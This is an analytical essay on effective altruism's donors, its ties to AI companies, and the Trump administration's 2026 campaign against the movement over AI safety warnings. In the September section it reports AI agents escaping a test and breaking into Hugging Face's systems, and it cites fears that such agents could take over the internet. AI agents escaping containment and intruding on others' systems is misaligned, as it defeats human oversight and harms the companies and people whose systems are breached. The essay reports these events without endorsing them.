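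The survivors depended more on one donor than before. In early 2024 Todd spoke to more than 25 people, mostly senior managers and researchers, about what the field needed. He concluded that $1 billion in a foundation independent of Open Philanthropy might be worth several times as much as $1 billion added to it. One reader objected that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy was choosing its grants very badly. Todd answered that any single team has blind spots, and that talented people don't want their careers to depend on so few decision-makers. Another reader thought a new funder would often fund things Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway, which seems a fair reason to expect a smaller benefit.

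Many of the people Todd spoke to considered communications the biggest problem facing both effective altruism and AI safety. Yet recruitment to AI safety grew, and so many junior people had joined that the field might now be short of managers and mentors to supervise them. Some recruiters had stopped introducing people to effective altruism first, because AI safety alone attracted more people. ChatGPT came out 19 days after FTX went bankrupt, so nobody can separate the damage the scandal did from the interest the chatbot created.

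### Why people stayed or left

When FTX's funding disappeared, people working on AI safety could apply to Open Philanthropy, join one of the growing number of safety teams at AI companies, or, within a year, work for the British government. Biosecurity researchers could turn to universities and health agencies as well as Open Philanthropy. Individual projects stopped, but good researchers in both fields could usually find other funding. Nuclear specialists outside government had far fewer alternatives. MacArthur was the largest remaining foundation in their field, and AI companies and health agencies had little reason to hire them.

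The nuclear field seems to have suffered more than biosecurity, despite having longer notice. MacArthur gave its grantees about three years and helped some of them look for other donors, while the Future Fund's grantees found out within days. Advance notice helps an organisation plan, but it doesn't ensure that another donor will step in.

MacArthur left the nuclear field because it could not see its grants producing the agreements it wanted, which is close to what effective altruists mean by a lack of tractability. Open Philanthropy mostly stayed out because it thought other risks deserved the money more, though neither funder thought nuclear war was a small danger. Longview used the same kind of reasoning to enter the field, since MacArthur's departure had made it more neglected.

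Nuclear work is especially vulnerable to funders leaving because its success is hard to see. James McKeon of Carnegie said in Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) that each day without a nuclear attack could count as a success, though he wanted a more specific measure. MacArthur had set specific goals with deadlines, which gave it a reason to leave. Carnegie has no such deadline. It has given about $180 million to nuclear work since 1983, an average of only a little over $4 million a year, and is now the field's largest private donor.

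## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in 2026

In September 2026, officials in the Trump administration began to blame effective altruism by name for the public's fear of AI. The movement now had a powerful enemy, unlike the nuclear specialists, who had lost their largest donor without making any enemies.

### Two weeks in September

The alarm had been building since July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,200 of its experimental AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In his farewell note, quoted in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage that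 gives models most of their abilities.

Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in an essay on Saturday, September 12. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that weekend and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Elon Musk also supported a slowdown.

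Trump replied on Monday with six social media posts. He called himself "the Hoax Buster", compared fears about AI to climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", as RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports. The same day he rang Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview in Los Angeles, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

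Trump's officials extended the attack to effective altruism. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X early that week. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. On September 16, an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and a caption promising that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). By the next day, Semafor was describing a meme campaign with effective altruists as the enemy (Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*).

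The following week a memo against the movement circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO as face of AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. It also covered abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not tie any of them directly to him.

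Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its most advanced models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission. Trump also had reasons unrelated to the movement to resist a slowdown. The midterm elections were weeks away, AI companies were supporting the stock market, and he believed China would gain from any delay.

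### Sacks's argument

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's AI adviser for the first year of the term and now co-chairs the president's science council. He had been attacking the movement since at least November 2025, when he claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in Fortune, traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict AI rules or a halt to advanced systems. She argues that much of their money comes from a small circle of donors that includes Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor.

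Sacks's argument is stronger without the claim that donors have brainwashed the public. Suppose a senator hears the same warning from a think tank, a group that tests AI models, a journalist and a fellow in her own office. Their agreement is good evidence if they reached their views separately, but if one foundation chose to fund all four partly because they already held that view, she has learned little more than she would have from the first. She could then be misled about how widely experts agree, even if all four are honest. Open Philanthropy has funded people in all four roles.

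The argument also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If slowing down would let China take the lead, as Sacks believes, then even a sincere error by a small network could do great damage, and the government has good reason to ask who funds the warnings. Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon, added an objection on democratic grounds. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims a special right to decide everyone's future. Cremer and Kemp had also objected to rule by a like-minded elite, but they wanted citizens, not companies, to have more power over technology.

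According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to growing competition from open-source AI. Trump asked in his posts why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that could bankrupt them. The hosts' theory would offer an answer, because a rule that is expensive for Anthropic could bankrupt a smaller competitor. Deborah Raji, who wanted more regulation of AI, had raised a similar worry in 2023.

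Sacks's evidence about public opinion is weaker. He cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought AI did more good than harm, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money". Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gives the same two figures, but it also gives similarly low ones for Canada (40 percent) and the Netherlands (36 percent), where the movement's donors have spent far less on persuading people. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

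Adelstein also pointed out that a risk does not become less serious because some rich people believe in it. Shared funding is a reason to give less weight to agreement among grantees, but it is little reason to discount warnings from people the movement doesn't pay. OpenAI's report of its own agents' attack embarrassed the company. Altman was asking for limits on a business he runs. A general slowdown would affect the leading companies first, but it might also protect their lead, so his motives are still open to question.

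Open Philanthropy told Fortune that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum saw the risks. Much of the money in Weiss-Blatt's total probably had little effect on public opinion, because a lot of Open Philanthropy's AI funding went to technical research.

Sacks's side has its own network. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), Axios reports that the president's science council includes the investor Marc Andreessen, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and another *All-In* host. Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews of new AI models after Sacks and industry leaders objected. Sacks has also endorsed a midterm election operation with more than $100 million to spend, partly on defeating candidates who want tougher rules. The senator in the example should be just as cautious when several AI investors tell her the danger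 is imaginary.

### The evidence for coordination

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, makes the most detailed case that effective altruists coordinated. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to use the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. Much of its evidence concerns *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28 in which 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

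Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at EA Global in 2016. He was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. This is good evidence that someone from the movement helped run the letter. The case against his colleague Steven Adler is weaker. Wang cites a job at the Roots of Progress Institute and calls its founder, Jason Crawford, an effective altruist, but Crawford is better known for arguing that technology should advance faster. Adler had also given money to a political committee that Anthropic largely funds through another group.

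Wang also notes that Congress responded quickly. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended FRONTIER Act the same day. Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors for 2025–26 and first among Obernolte's. Such rankings combine donations from a company's employees and its political committee, so they don't show that Anthropic bought either bill. Both bills were probably in preparation before the disclosure, but it is normal for members of Congress to wait for an event that will get a bill noticed.

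The letter's organisers clearly worked together, as petition organisers must. None of this shows that they told 1,300 employees what to think or had planned for the attack on Hugging Face. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), the Washington Examiner made a related allegation about the backers of organisations that warn about AI. Its point about independence is fair, and groups that share a backer should disclose it prominently when they comment on the same bill.

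One effective altruist complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea of a well-run conspiracy. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a LessWrong user who works on AI safety wrote that many people in the San Francisco Bay Area treat legislation as beyond their control. The writer found that congressional staff wanted to talk to safety researchers, but the researchers seldom contacted them.

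### The movement's money at OpenAI and Anthropic

The movement's ties to AI companies are easier to document. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed at the time that he shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She is now Karnofsky's wife and the president of Anthropic, which he joined in 2025. The memo's author called these connections "the Anthropic knot".

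People still disagree about what the grant changed. In a 2024 post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI said it had raised less than $45 million from him as a nonprofit and more than $90 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy's grant was therefore around a fifth of the donations OpenAI received, enough to matter in its early years. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than thirty times the grant, so it seems unlikely that OpenAI would have stayed small without Open Philanthropy. The grant may have sped up some early research, though nobody can say by how much.

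The board seat was supposed to give the foundation some influence over safety. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had also worked for Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Toner then left the board. Any influence the foundation had gained through the grant was not enough to control the company once employees and investors opposed the board.

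The movement's donors invested in Anthropic from the start. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz also took part. Bankman-Fried's FTX put about $500 million into a $580 million round the next year, which made it the source of about 70 percent of the first $704 million Anthropic raised. Amazon and Google later invested far more. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its stake, by then about 8 percent of the company, for roughly $1.3 billion in 2024, so FTX has no influence over Anthropic today.

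Scribner cites Time magazine's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, but notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Daniela told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." The critic Émile Torres nonetheless calls Dario one of the very first effective altruists and Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026). Dario did advise Open Philanthropy and had friends in the movement, but Anthropic also has to satisfy customers and investors who have no interest in the movement's aims.

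### Too close to the industry

Other critics think the movement has grown too close to AI companies. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), Connor Williams also calls it "too open to handing the future to AI" and wants humanists to take the lead instead. In the same magazine, AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. Some of the movement's harshest critics come from groups it funded, including Hendrycks's organisation, which has taken money from Open Philanthropy.

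The financial conflict is real. Moskovitz moved a stake in Anthropic worth roughly $500 million to his charity. If a strict law halved the stake's value, the charity would lose $250 million, more than Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team gave away in 2025. The charity's staff might still support the law because they believe human survival is at stake, but it would greatly reduce their future budget. Torres expects the conflict to grow when Anthropic goes public, because the sale of shares could bring the movement billions of dollars.

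Several left-wing writers also criticised the movement that autumn. Jacob Davis argued in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that its money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. He mentioned that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, had hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud over FTX. Gyauch-Lewis wrote in the New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Futrelle wrote in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (2026) that the movement's excesses were far worse than the talk of AI doom that Trump complained about.

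Sacks says the movement wants to strangle the AI industry, while Williams says it is too entangled with the industry to stop it. Both can be partly right, because the same donors helped start Anthropic and paid for groups that want to regulate it. If Sacks is right, we would expect the movement's groups to back strict limits even when Anthropic objects, but if Williams is right, we would expect them to go quiet about those limits. Someone could test this by comparing the groups' positions on bills with Anthropic's, but a list of donations isn't enough to settle it.

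Congress may try to address the conflict of interest. According to the LessWrong user, people involved in drafting a bill were considering rules for government-licensed organisations that test AI models. One proposed rule would exclude testers who take money from funders affiliated with AI companies. Because of Moskovitz's investment, this could exclude anyone Coefficient Giving supports. Another would allow only for-profit testers. The user feared that the rules would shut out METR and Apollo Research in favour of less able companies. The account is second-hand and doesn't name its sources, because the conversations took place under a rule against identifying speakers. Banning money from affiliated funders would make testers more independent of Anthropic, but a for-profit tester that depends on AI companies for its fees also has a conflict of interest.

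### Who else is worried

In a Politico poll cited by Nolan and Forlini, 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Effective altruists are far too few to have persuaded that many people directly. Their arguments probably reached some of the public through company leaders such as Amodei, and others may have got the idea from films or news about the July attack. "Moderate" is also vague, and some people might call even a 1 percent chance of losing everything a moderate risk.

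Few of these worried people had become activists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March protest outside Anthropic's office that attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Effective altruism's membership is much like that, though a protest in San Francisco would attract a fairly unusual crowd anyway. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* claims that at least one populist campaign against AI, Humans First, also began in effective altruism.

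Support in Congress extends well beyond politicians who would have much sympathy for a billionaire's foundation.

| Proposal in Congress | Sponsors | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Makers must be able to shut their systems down |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican); Lori Trahan (Democrat) for a revised version | A federal regulator, without binding safety standards in the revised version |
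| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Government approval before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | One Republican among its backers | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | A new agency to enforce the ban, and a pause in advanced development |

Groups with ties to the movement supplied some of the arguments behind proposals like these. ControlAI and MIRI have drafted their own texts, and METR specialised in testing models for dangerous abilities before such testing became a common demand in Congress. The movement also helps to train congressional staff through Horizon. It is not known whether its people wrote any of these five texts. Sanders has spent his career attacking the political influence of billionaires, and his proposal is the strictest of the five, so it would be strange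 to credit it to Moskovitz's money.

At the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres called on November 23 for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Some of the movement's influence on him is visible. In June 2023 he cited scientists and experts who had compared the threat from AI to nuclear war, evidently referring to the statement the Center for AI Safety had organised two weeks earlier. Tallinn also sat on the AI advisory body he set up later that year. But the body had 39 members, and a UN leader has many other reasons to want an international agreement on a powerful technology. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had called for urgent action in September because of "unprecedented risks".

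Trade unions mostly worry about jobs, pay and the copying of performers' voices and faces, and these concerns sometimes lead them to support laws against catastrophic risk. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models. The Center for AI Safety's political arm, which had effective altruist money, had co-sponsored the bill, and the union's support made it politically stronger. It is not known whether any effective altruist money has reached the unions' own campaigns on AI.

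The Catholic Church came to AI risk through its teaching on war and human dignity. *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican document on AI from January 2025, discusses autonomous weapons and mentions the concern of "some AI researchers" that the technology poses an existential risk. The Vatican thus got this vocabulary from AI researchers, though the document doesn't name them. In October 2025, Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both signed a call for a ban on superintelligence organised by the Future of Life Institute. The institute has received large gifts from Musk and Buterin, but there is no sign that it paid for the Church's work on AI.

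Scientists are the hardest group to separate from the movement. Yoshua Bengio has said that ChatGPT made him take the danger seriously, which suggests that events influenced him more than donors did. But when he founded LawZero in 2025 to develop safer AI, its backers included Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Even Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers came from AI Impacts, a project that Open Philanthropy has supported. That funding helps explain why the survey was conducted, but not how the researchers answered it.

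AI catastrophe would therefore probably still get attention if effective altruists abandoned the subject, but detailed policy work might stop. A union or a bishop can demand safe AI without having anyone who can design a test for it, and the people who can design such tests are still disproportionately likely to have worked for an organisation the movement funded.

### Effects by December 2026

None of the five proposals in the table had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, though not necessarily because of the campaign. Politico had reported an impasse over a Senate bill on September 11, three days before Trump's posts. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act are stricter than most of what Congress was considering in the summer, so the attacks have not deterred every legislator. The LessWrong user thought in November that a bipartisan bill might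 pass in the next session. Basu reports a longer-term fear inside AI companies that voters will come to see warnings about catastrophe as anti-Trump politics, which could happen even if no Republican changes their vote this year.

Public opinion seems to have moved against the administration. Nolan and Forlini write that hostility to AI appeared to grow after the campaign began. Trump may have drawn attention to the danger by denying it, but Americans were also reading about Coxon, the July attack and unpopular data centres. Separating these causes would require polls in which the same pollster asked the same question before and after September 14.

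The campaign's effect on the movement's funding is not yet known, since foundations often report grants months after making them. The government has ways to hurt nonprofits. A September 2 letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) cited a New York Post report that the Treasury was planning to challenge the tax exemptions of left-leaning organisations before the midterms. That report came out before the campaign, and the groups it named included the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center but none from effective altruism. The effect on hiring is also unknown. The draft rules for testing organisations could damage both funding and hiring if they passed, because one rule would stop testers from hiring AI company employees for a period after they resigned.

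People were already dropping the label before Trump's officials attacked it. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill wrote that some people saw effective altruism as a legacy movement that would fade away, and he complained that much of the movement had adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX collapsed. LawAI had stopped mentioning the movement in its public language by early 2026, and Anthropic's leaders had been disowning the term for at least a year. Any estimate of how many people avoid the name because of the attacks would have to exclude those who already avoided it.

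Some members have defended the name since September. Peter Singer answered the Pentagon in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), citing the Economist for the claim that most people who know what the movement stands for support it. That claim doesn't cover people who first heard of effective altruism as an insult. Abi Olvera, who discovered the movement while working as a diplomat, wrote in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) that much of the movement was staying silent, although many members, including some in AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill everyone. By November, AFP was reporting that the movement wanted to explain itself (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, eNCA, 2026). The next EA Survey may show whether the remaining members have changed their priorities.
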